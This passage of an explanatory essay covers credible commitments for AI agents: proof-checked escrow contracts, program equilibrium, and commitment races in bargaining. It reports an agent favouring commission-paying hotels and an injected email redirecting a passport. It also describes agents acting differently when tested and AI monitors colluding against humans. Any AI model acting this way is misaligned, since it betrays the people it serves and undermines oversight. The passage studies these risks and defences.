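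This works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The agent does the harder work of finding the proof, and nobody has to trust the agent because the proof can be checked. Computer scientists have divided the work this way since the 1990s in "proof-carrying code", where a program comes with a proof of its own safety. The approach has become more practical for AI agents because language models can now find many formal proofs themselves. The agents in this system write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics.

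### The travel contract

The paper's main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent. Before work begins, the Airlock takes custody of the passport and of a €300 fee in escrow. Three rules must then hold at every moment:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000 to travel, including fees. The €300 escrow is separate.
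- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel that the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

Because no formula can determine whether a hotel is good, the parties agree on a language model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records the rating and returns the same one if the agent submits the same evidence again.

The agency earns its €300 when the family has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

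In the paper's sample session, the agent notices that the Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission and tries to book a night there for €260. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating twice and gets a 5 each time, so it books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900 instead. Later it downloads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and the Airlock blocks the transfer. The Airlock also rejects the agent's attempt to collect the fee while the visa is still pending. Once the visa and all the bookings are in place, the agent proves that the goal has been reached, and the agency receives its fee without needing the family's approval.

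The Airlock rejects both calls only because they would break a rule. It does not detect the commission or identify the email as an attack.

### Why the agent cannot prove the Belvedere booking

To see exactly what the agent would have to prove, let *s* be the current state of the Airlock's records, such as the bookings, ratings and money committed so far. Write C(*s*) for the claim that this state satisfies all the rules. Each tool comes with a model D of what it might do, where D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) means that a call with input *i* in state *s* could lead to state *s′*. The agent must prove:

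**For every state *s′*, if D(*i*, *s*, *s′*), then C(*s′*).**

In words, every state that the call could lead to must satisfy the rules, including states partway through the call. The agent may not see everything in the records, so the proof must work for every current state that satisfies the rules and fits what the agent can see. The proof must also show that D allows at least one outcome, because otherwise the statement would be trivially true for a call that the model did not cover.

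The Belvedere call could result in a state where the hotel is booked for the first night. The rules require every booked hotel to have a rating of at least 7, and the Belvedere has no rating. C(*s′*) is false for that state, so the statement that the agent has to prove is also false. A more intelligent agent would also fail, because a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement.

The Aurora booking passes because the hotel has an 8 and the total commitment is €900, which is below €2,000. This leaves €1,100 for the other two nights. If the agent spent €600 on the second night, the total would be €1,500. The Airlock would then reject a €600 room for the third night, because it would bring the total to €2,100, but would accept a €500 room. The family does not need to set a limit for each night, because the agent can divide the budget between them in any way.

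The world may change while the agent prepares a proof. The Airlock keeps running its own checks during this time. A proof must remain valid for a stated number of these checks, and then it expires. The Airlock also tracks the deadline, and can end the contract and start the refund without the agent.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold from when the contract starts until it closes, whatever requests or proofs the agent submits, even if the agent is malicious. They also prove that the fee is paid only if the goal has been reached, and that a contract with a deadline begins settlement or termination by that deadline. They provide a Lean-checked version of the proofs.

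These guarantees require that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs the software the parties agreed on, and that the agent has no way around the Airlock, but they do not require the agent to be honest. The parties can verify the Airlock's software through "remote attestation", in which a processor produces signed evidence of what it is running.

The assumptions about the outside world are harder to justify. The tool models must include everything that could happen, and the Airlock's records must be accurate. If a hotel adds a €50 charge that the booking model does not allow for, the trip can exceed its budget even though every proof was correct. The rules must also express what the family wants. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption and what should happen if it fails, perhaps with deposits or insurance to cover losses.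 Some of these arrangements would be ordinary contracts, which the family might have to enforce in court.

The guarantees also do not ensure that the trip will happen. An agent that cannot find proofs cannot act, and the family might only get its €300 back after 30 days. The paper does not test how often agents find the proofs they need, or what resources this takes. It proposes measuring completed tasks as well as violations, because a system could avoid all violations by rejecting everything.

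The construction covers only one agent under one contract. The researchers leave chains of subcontracts and groups of agents with shared resources to a second paper. The construction therefore cannot yet handle a full version of the towel deal, in which both the hotel's agent and the supplier's agent are under control.

But the hotel could use the system to control its own agent. A rule keeping total commitments below €10,000 would block the €14,000 order and the second of two €8,000 orders. Unlike a payment mandate, it could also block the acceptance itself, because sending a message is a tool call. Acceptances in ordinary language can be hard to recognise, so the hotel should give the agent a separate tool for placing orders and tell suppliers that only orders placed with that tool bind it.

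### Preventing a breach or paying for it

Contract law mostly deals with promises after they are broken. A court usually orders the party that broke the contract to pay damages, enough money to put the other side where it would have been if the contract had been performed. The threat of damages gives people a reason to keep their promises, but they can still break them.

For the passport, prevention is clearly better than compensation. If the agent sends a copy to a criminal, no payment can take the information back. Prevention also helps when the other side has no money to pay damages, or when a claim is too small to be worth a lawsuit, since few families would sue a foreign travel agency over €300.

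For goods like towels, it can be useful to let a party break a promise and pay damages. Suppose the supplier has promised the hotel 1,000 towels for €14,000, and a hospital that urgently needs towels offers €18,000 for the same ones. The hotel can buy similar towels elsewhere for €15,000. If the supplier sells to the hospital and pays the hotel €1,000 in damages, the supplier keeps €17,000 instead of €14,000. The hotel still gets its towels for €14,000 overall, and the hospital gets the towels it needs.

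If software had locked the towels to the hotel's order, the supplier would have had to ask the hotel to release them. The hotel might agree in return for part of the €3,000 gain, but only if someone with the power to change the contract was available in time. However, the damages courts award often leave out the buyer's legal costs and wasted time, so a hotel that depends on punctual deliveries might still prefer the lock.

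Courts can also take unforeseen events into account. Suppose the consulate in the travel contract outsources its visa applications to a visa centre. A human travel agent would check with the family and send the passport there, but the Airlock would reject the call because the centre is not on the approved list. Unless the family and the agency could amend the contract, the 30 days would run out and the agency would lose its fee through no fault of its own. A court could consider whether "the consulate" included a centre that processes applications for it, or whether the change excused the agency.

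### When the specification is wrong

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield for the point that no contract covers everything its parties care about. They accept that enforcing a contract's clauses cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms. Courts fill some gaps in ordinary contracts, such as a missing delivery date, but software enforces only the terms someone wrote down.

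The travel contract has gaps. The paper's formula for the goal requires a hotel for each night and a visa, but not that the three hotels be in the same city. Unless the booking tool offered only suitable hotels, the agency could earn its fee by booking hotels too far apart for a practical trip. The contract also gives the agent no reason to save money. The agent could spend the whole €2,000 on hotels rated exactly 7 that pay the agency a commission, even if better hotels cost half as much. The Airlock stopped the agent from booking the Belvedere, but the agent can still favour the agency wherever the rules allow it. Because an AI model rates the hotels, a hotel could also write its description to win a high score.

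Payment limits can also go wrong through confusion over units. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50. For a total budget across several payments, it does not state the unit, and the example is 1000.00. If a developer entered a €10,000 budget in cents, as 1,000,000, the payment software might read it as a million euros. The manager's signature would then be valid evidence that the hotel had authorised the larger sum. The software would let the payments through, whereas a supplier's employee who saw such a budget for towels would suspect a mistake, and a court could take that into account.

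Better drafting would catch many of these errors. Ciliberto and colleagues propose "formalizer" agents that turn the parties' wishes into precise rules, explain the rules in plain language, and search for outcomes that satisfy the rules but that nobody wants. For example, a formalizer might show the family a trip with hotels in three cities and ask whether they would accept it. Reviewed templates for common deals would help too. Neither can cover every situation, and a formalizer may misunderstand what the family wants.

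It therefore makes sense to use software for rules that are easy to state and harmful to break, such as a spending cap or a list of people who may receive a passport. Disputes about whether towels are soft enough, or whether a flood excuses a late delivery, are better left to people. The parties can also go to court after the software has acted. If an escrow program pays a supplier who sent rags instead of towels, a judge may be unable to reverse the transfer but can order the supplier to return the money.

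## How credible commitments make cooperation possible

Courts and escrow programs make a promise costly or impossible to break. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the supplier and the hotel, that can be enough to make both cooperate, even if neither cares about the other. With software, each side can also commit without a court or a locked account, by letting the other read the program that will act for it.

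### Contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the original game, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the hotel and the supplier sign a contract under which a side that defects pays the other *d*. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

As with the penalty considered earlier, any payment above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other side does. But this payment goes to the honest side, which would receive nothing from a fine paid to the state.

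If only the supplier defects, ordinary damages come to 3, because the hotel expected 3 and got 0. With certain enforcement, the game becomes:

| | Hotel cooperates | Hotel defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Supplier defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A lone defector now ends up with 2, which is 1 less than it would get by cooperating. The two sides' combined total also falls by 1, from 6 to 5. Damages of this kind make whoever breaks a contract bear the whole joint loss and let it keep any joint gain. That is why the towel supplier could profit by selling to the hospital and compensating the hotel, while a supplier that sends shoddy towels would bear the resulting loss itself.

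Enforcement is rarely certain, though. If the court enforces the contract with probability *q*, a lone defector gets 5 − 3*q* on average. This is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating only if *q* is above two thirds. If *q* is one half, a lone defector averages 3.5, so it does better by cheating an honest partner than by cooperating. The honest partner averages 1.5, which is still better than the 1 it would get by cheating back. If neither side randomizes, the stable outcomes are those in which one side cheats and the other cooperates anyway. If *q* is below one third, mutual defection is the only equilibrium again.

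Legal costs can further weaken a contract's power to deter defection. If the hotel has an even chance of winning 3 and a lawsuit costs it 2, it will not sue, and a supplier that knows this can defect without risk. The parties could write larger damages into the contract, but common-law courts may refuse to enforce a clause they regard as a penalty. Escrow helps by raising the probability that the cheated side gets its money.

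Both sides have good reason to sign a contract that works, because they get 3 each if both sign. If either refuses, they play the original game and get 1 each.

### Learning agents that sign contracts

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies whether selfish programs can learn to use contracts like these. It trains them with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between the agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the agents may still act as they like, but nobody can break the contract because the transfers are automatically built into their rewards.

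They prove that, in theory, this solves every such dilemma if all agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. Every equilibrium then maximises the agents' total reward. The theorem covers subgame-perfect equilibria, which exclude outcomes that depend on a threat nobody would carry out.

The total may be divided very unevenly, because the proposing agent can offer the others just enough to make them accept and keep the rest of the gain. Letting several agents make proposals does not fix this, because the theorem then fails. An agent may behave badly early on to improve its position when another agent makes an offer.

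The researchers tested the idea in five games with two, four and eight agents, and ran each test five times. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup, in which agents earn reward by eating apples that grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others and the apples stop growing. Under a contract, an agent could receive reward for each piece of waste it removed. In another game, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars could give them reward for letting it through.

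The researchers compared contracts with agents trained separately and selfishly, with a single controller trained to maximise the total reward, and with "gifting", in which agents can give each other reward but don't have to. Gifting is the most useful comparison because in most of the games it allowed transfers as large as the contracts did, so it differed mainly in lacking commitment.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total in groups of all three sizes, while separate training and gifting both led to poor outcomes. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, however, ordinary training with contracts did badly, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. The researchers therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts first, and then learn which ones to propose and accept. Agents trained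 this way matched or beat the single controller in almost every version of the three complex games. The exception was a two-agent apple-harvesting game with so much space that the agents hardly got in each other's way, where separate training did best.

These results support the theory, but under favorable conditions. The researchers designed the form of each contract by hand and let the agents choose only one number, such as the payment per piece of waste. The simulation also enforced every contract perfectly and recorded exactly who had cleaned the river. A contract for towels would need some way to observe their quality.

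### Programs that read each other

Even without a court or escrow program, the hotel and the supplier can commit through their own software. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a program to choose their action. A shared computer runs both programs and lets each read the other's text, so each program can base its action on that text.

Tennenholtz's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma takes one line. If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate, and otherwise defect.

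If both sides submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If the hotel submits anything else, the supplier's program defects, so the hotel gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*. The hotel no longer gains by defecting because any change to its program makes the supplier's program defect, whereas in the original game the supplier's action did not depend on the hotel's.

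Tennenholtz also proves that the program equilibria of any game produce exactly the combinations of payoffs that meet two conditions. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that the players can reach them by choosing their actions independently, perhaps at random. Each player must also get at least what it could secure if all the others did their worst to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player can always defect. The programs that sustain these payoffs contain the agreed actions and a punishment for anyone who submits a different text.

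The theorem covers unfair bargains as well as fair ones. Suppose the programs make the hotel always cooperate and the supplier cooperate only half the time. The supplier then averages 4 and the hotel 1.5. The hotel would prefer mutual cooperation, but it cannot gain by submitting another program, because it would then get at most 1.

Exact matching prevents cooperation between programs that behave the same way but are written differently. If someone adds a comment to the hotel's program, both sides defect, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. The same happens if one programmer uses Python and the other C++. A hotel and a supplier with agents from different companies would therefore practically never cooperate. Programmers could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to approve each one in advance. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014),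 in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot that bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than on how that program is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

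Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though the reason is harder to see. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so one might expect both to find no proof and defect. Critch (2016) writes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that without hints all of them got it wrong at first.

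The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. For two FairBots, let P be the statement that both cooperate.

1. Suppose P is provable. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
2. That argument uses only the text of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out. It can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true.
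3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, and by combining this with L it can prove P. The theorem assumes that P is true if it is provable, so P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P is true, which is L itself. So the system has proved L, and P follows.

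The same logic can also lead to defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. When two such programs meet, Löb's theorem applies to the statement that both defect, so they do, even though the program sounds more trusting than FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues also solve the open problem of what happens when the trusting program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates and loses.

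A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that two FairBots that only search proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if their limits are high enough. The two programs can have different source code and even be written in different programming languages.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 3 points, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

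### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what another program will do by running it. But if the hotel's program runs the supplier's, which runs the hotel's, and so on, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a little randomness. With a small probability ε, its program cooperates without running the other. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would act toward it, and does the same.

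Suppose both sides use this program with ε = 10%. The hotel's program might run as follows:

1. It does not cooperate outright, so it simulates the supplier's program.
2. The simulated supplier's program does not cooperate outright either, and simulates the hotel's program.
3. This inner copy of the hotel's program happens to draw the 10% chance and cooperates.
4. The simulated supplier's program copies it and cooperates.
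5. The hotel's real program copies that result and cooperates.

The supplier's real program goes through its own chain, which may be longer or shorter. Every chain ends with a program that cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that choice, so both sides always cooperate. A chain involves ten runs on average, counting the real program, and only about one chain in 200 needs more than 50. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

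A supplier that always defects against this program averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, compared with 3 for cooperating, because the hotel cooperates 10% of the time and defects otherwise.

However, if the probability ε is too high, a supplier could gain by cheating occasionally. Suppose it defects with a tiny probability δ. It gains 2 points each time the hotel cooperates anyway, or about 2δ on average. But with probability (1 − ε)δ, the hotel's program simulates a defection and copies it, and the supplier loses 3 points, or about 3(1 − ε)δ on average. The supplier gains nothing by cheating if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε can be at most one third. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two thirds for a version of the game in which a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5.

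In the same paper he shows that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, Oesterheld's program will too, and Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with them too after a small change that lets it tolerate a program that occasionally cooperates with defectors. So the hotel and the supplier can cooperate without choosing the same method. The program that demands an exact copy cooperates with none of these three programs.

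Simulation becomes harder with a third player, such as a carrier. If each program simulates both of the others 90% of the time, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation they run. Each program passes on a shortened sequence, so every simulation has fewer levels left than the one that started it. With shared random numbers, the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its guaranteed minimum. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation without shared random numbers cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's exact matching can.

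### Lawyers, advertisements and other devices

People can also make this kind of commitment without a program, by hiring a lawyer. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both spouses do well to hire flexible lawyers, because a spouse who switches to a tough one makes the other spouse's lawyer aggressive too.

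Kalai and colleagues use the term *commitment device* for anything that chooses a player's action in this way. A device responds to the other player's device rather than to the resulting action, which matters because promises about actions can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. A newspaper could avoid this by accepting only advertisements that determine the shop's own price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

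According to the theorem, every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of commitment devices whose equilibria produce every pair of payoffs the players could reach together, as long as each player gets at least the minimum it can guarantee itself. The devices are voluntary, so either player can ignore them and play the original game without the other's device reacting to its choice.

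This goes further than Tennenholtz's theorem, because the players can coordinate their random choices. Suppose two companies want the same indivisible item. If one fights and the other gives way, the one that fights gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. The fair solution is to toss a coin for the item, which gives each company an average of 5. If the companies' programs randomize independently, they will sometimes both fight or both give way, and the highest average they can both get equally is 3.125 each.

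The companies can toss the coin without trusting anyone. Each secretly picks 1 or 2. One company gets the item if the numbers match, and the other gets it if they differ. A company that picks at random has an even chance of getting the item, whatever the other picks.

These theorems assume that the players know each other's payoffs, but in a negotiation the supplier usually knows its own costs and the hotel does not. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to private information, but only for outcomes that give no one a reason to misrepresent what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose private information only if the other side's device meets certain conditions. It gives examples in which these devices lead to an efficient deal that ordinary voluntary disclosure would not achieve.

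### Whether the visible program is the one that runs

Reading the hotel's program helps the supplier only if the hotel uses that program. In Tennenholtz's setting, the shared computer guarantees this. Without that guarantee, the hotel could show the supplier a FairBot and then run a program that defects. The supplier's program would still cooperate, and the hotel would get 5 instead of 3.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whatever action the first player wants. They prove that if both players can do this, and neither randomizes between programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, even though the players can read each other's programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection.

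Such a replacement is easy to hide when the agent is a large neural network. A hotel could publish a fingerprint of its agent's weights, but this would not prove that the provider had loaded those weights. Remote attestation, which proof-carrying contracts use to verify the Airlock, could in principle prove it. The attestation would also have to cover the agent's instructions, its tools and whatever it has stored from earlier conversations, because a change to any of them can alter the agent's behaviour and undo the commitment.

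A small program that surrounds the network is much easier to verify. The Airlock works this way, since the parties check its software but not the agent inside it. The hotel could likewise show the supplier a short program that controls the hotel's money and pays if the supplier's program has locked in delivery. A language model could still negotiate the price, but it could not override the payment rule. This is probably the most realistic version for companies that want to use these ideas now. The small program makes the commitment, and the commitment can cover only actions that software controls and can check.

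### Whether anyone can understand the program

FairBot has to prove what the other program will do, which Cooper and colleagues warn may be difficult or impossible if that program is a large neural network. A proof can follow the structure of a ten-line program, but a network's decision comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

AI has made proofs about small programs easier to produce. Duclaux and colleagues used agents based on Anthropic's models to write most of a computer-checked version of their theory, which runs to about 159,000 lines and took around two months. But the programs it covers are tiny, and even their proof searches would be impractical to run, so the researchers instead proved what the searches would find. A program might avoid the search by asking its opponent to supply the proof, as the Airlock does with its agent, but someone would still need to find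 a proof about the network.

Simulation looks more promising because nobody has to understand the network, but the supplier would need the weights and private instructions of the hotel's agent to run it. Providers guard the weights of their best models, and the instructions would reveal that the hotel can pay up to €10,000. The supplier could instead send test messages to the agent while it stays on the provider's servers. Duclaux and colleagues point out that such tests deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell them from the real negotiation. An agent that recognises a test can cooperate in it and defect when money is at stake, and Oesterheld's program would copy the answer from the test and cooperate with a defector.

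Cooper and colleagues suggest that the "program" could also be a prompt that a human writes and a language model interprets. The supplier could understand "cooperate if the other prompt commits its agent to cooperate" without mathematics. This makes the hotel's intention clear, but the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

There has been little research on learned programs. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the only machine-learning work on program equilibrium published by then used the structure of Oesterheld's program on simple games and left the system only a few numbers to learn.

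Programs may not need to understand each other completely to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight simple programs, including FairBot, that receive a signal about which program they face. They varied how much of the uncertainty the signal removed, from none to all of it, and how cautious the programs were, meaning how sure a program must be that its opponent is the kind it would cooperate with.

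The researchers found a sharp threshold for each level of caution. If programs had to be 80% sure, one type of signal produced only mutual defection when it removed 47% of the uncertainty, but full cooperation became an equilibrium at 48%. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, and every population ended up cooperating at 48%. The threshold was 14% if programs had to be only 50% sure, and only full transparency was enough if they had to be certain. A second type of signal, based on how similar the programs' code was, produced the same pattern.

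So partial knowledge can be enough if programs accept some risk. But a program that cooperates on partial knowledge will sometimes cooperate with a defector, which FairBot never does. The thresholds also come from eight hand-picked programs, and nobody knows how to measure the same quantity for two language models. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hope that research into the internal workings of neural networks will help to close it. They are mainly interested in cases where people use one AI system to check another, and where cooperation between the systems would mean collusion against the humans. They argue that it is important in such cases to control how much the systems can learn about each other.

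### Settling on the same equilibrium

Even with perfectly readable programs, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If the supplier submits a program that always defects, the hotel can do no better than defect as well, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Among the eight programs with full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and full defection.

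Their simulated populations nevertheless all ended up cooperating. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of the populations did. The result for the original eight programs assumes an answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, which affects two of the pairings. If that assumption is wrong, the figure for those eight is 95.9%. This is good evidence that cooperation can spread among these programs, but the spread depends on many rounds of trial and selection, which a hotel and a supplier that meet once have not had.

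AI agents can discuss which commitments to make before they make them. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem of choosing matching commitments to the one facing a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of different contracts. A sale happens only if both sign the same contract, which is unlikely if they choose in silence and quite likely if they discuss it. Programs such as FairBot and Oesterheld's reduce the need for discussion because they let agents cooperate without agreeing on a text.

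Talking is less useful if the two sides want different equilibria. The supplier prefers the pair of programs that gives it 4 and the hotel 1.5, and the hotel prefers the reverse. If each submits its favourite version of the exact-matching program, the texts differ and both get 1. If the supplier can publish its program first and cannot take it back, the hotel must choose between accepting 1.5 and getting at most 1.

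## How credible commitments can make outcomes worse

A supplier that publishes its program first and cannot take it back gains because it can no longer compromise. The economist Thomas Schelling described this tactic in the 1950s, using house sales and wage talks as examples. It can win one side a larger share of a deal, but it can also prevent a deal. A commitment that suits both sides may also harm someone else.

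### Binding oneself to win a larger share

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considers a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the seller knows this, calling $16,000 a final offer won't work. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

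Another of Schelling's buyers is an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. An AI agent with a spending cap is in much the same position if the other side can see the cap and nobody can raise it in time. But the tactic fails if the seller has already committed to accepting no less than $19,000.

Suppose two agents have 10 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Without commitments, they would split it equally. Before they talk, each can bind itself to demand 8, without knowing whether the other is doing the same.

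| | B commits to 8 | B does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 8** | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| **A does not commit** | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

Committing brings an agent 8 instead of 5 if its rival has not committed, but 0 instead of 2 if its rival has. In two equilibria, one agent commits and the other gives in, and nothing is wasted. But there may be nothing to determine which agent gives in if, for example, both run on the same model with similar instructions.

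There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent commits with the same probability *p*. Committing brings 8(1 − *p*) on average, and not committing brings 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*). An agent randomises only if the two are equal, which gives *p* = 0.6. The talks fail when both agents commit, which happens 36% of the time. Each agent's expected payoff is 3.2, compared with 5 if neither could commit.

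Greedier commitments do more damage:

| Demand | Each commits | Talks fail | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% of the time | 4% | 4.8 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

An agent that gives in to a demand for 9 gets only 1, so it has little to lose by committing too.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, commitment helps because it removes the temptation to cheat. Here there was nothing to cheat on, and being able to commit tempted the parties to take more for themselves.

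### When a commitment might not hold

Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's argument into a formal model in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) sets out a simplified version. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each player privately learns its penalty for backing down. With probability *q* the penalty is so high that the player cannot back down, and otherwise there is no penalty. Each player then decides whether to stick to its demand.

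Each player hopes to be stuck while the other is free to give in. For any value of *q*, there is an equilibrium in which the players make incompatible demands. The talks then fail if both are stuck, which happens with probability *q*², or 9% of the time if *q* is 30%. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of failure, because a player who thinks the other can probably back down has more reason to try a greedy demand.

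Dutta also finds conditions under which the risk disappears. Suppose both players would lose the same amount by backing down, that amount can fall anywhere in a range, and both learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. The player with the smaller demand then gets what it demanded, because its offer is easier to accept. Each player therefore wants to make the smaller demand, so incompatible demands are no longer an equilibrium.

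Those conditions fit politicians better than software. A leader who breaks a public promise loses some support, and everyone can see roughly how much. A program that blocks payments above €10,000 is closer to Crawford's assumption, because lifting the block is either impossible or takes almost no effort and carries almost no penalty.

People also do better than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide €12. One proposed a split, and the other set the smallest share they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, responders could announce a binding minimum first. Most asked for about half, although the theory predicts that selfish responders would demand €10. In another version, both people could commit, and they tended to commit to about half each. In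 the late rounds of these two versions, almost no money was lost to disagreement, while pairs without commitments still often failed to agree.

Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. So the power to commit need not cause waste if both sides agree on what a fair share is, though AI agents from different providers might not agree on that.

### Commitment races

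Schelling also imagines people who bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer as soon as it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If both sides sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives, there is no sale. A bargainer can benefit from being known not to receive messages, because the other side's commitment cannot deter someone who has not heard of it.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to advanced AI systems that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Once such a system learns of a credible commitment, it gives in, because that is then its best option. It also makes commitments of its own whenever it expects others to give in. Each system therefore has an incentive to commit before it learns what the others have done, and perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to commit to. The order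 here depends on whether a system already knows about the other's commitment when it chooses, not on clock time.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair bargain, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying. Years later they meet and fight. The same thing can happen when two agents divide 10 units. If one has committed to accepting no less than 5 and the other no less than 6, they get nothing, although neither was trying to exploit anyone.

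Critics object that a system clever enough to be dangerous would see the problem coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure is to commit early, when the system may be less wise than it will become. Critics also object that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. The reply is that humans cannot bind themselves by editing their own code, and that a powerful AI system may care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, and people who study it disagree about whether it can be solved, even in theory.

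*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a system can resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported "a potentially fatal flaw" and claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Waiting to simulate the other side does protect a system from this pressure, but if both sides wait, they can make conflicting commitments, as with Schelling's crossed letters.

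The race argument shows that parties have an incentive to commit too early, but the strength of that incentive depends on the situation. A hotel that receives an ultimatum can buy its towels elsewhere, and Dutta cites work by Compte and Jehiel in which outside options can cancel the effect of stubborn bargainers. The danger is greatest when two parties cannot avoid each other and cannot undo what they have done.

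### Commitments that depend on the other side

Agents that can read each other's commitments can make their own depend on what they read. As in program equilibrium, an agent could bind itself to an equal split with any agent that has done the same. It still needs a rule for agents that demand more than half, because always giving in would reward them and always refusing would prevent a deal.

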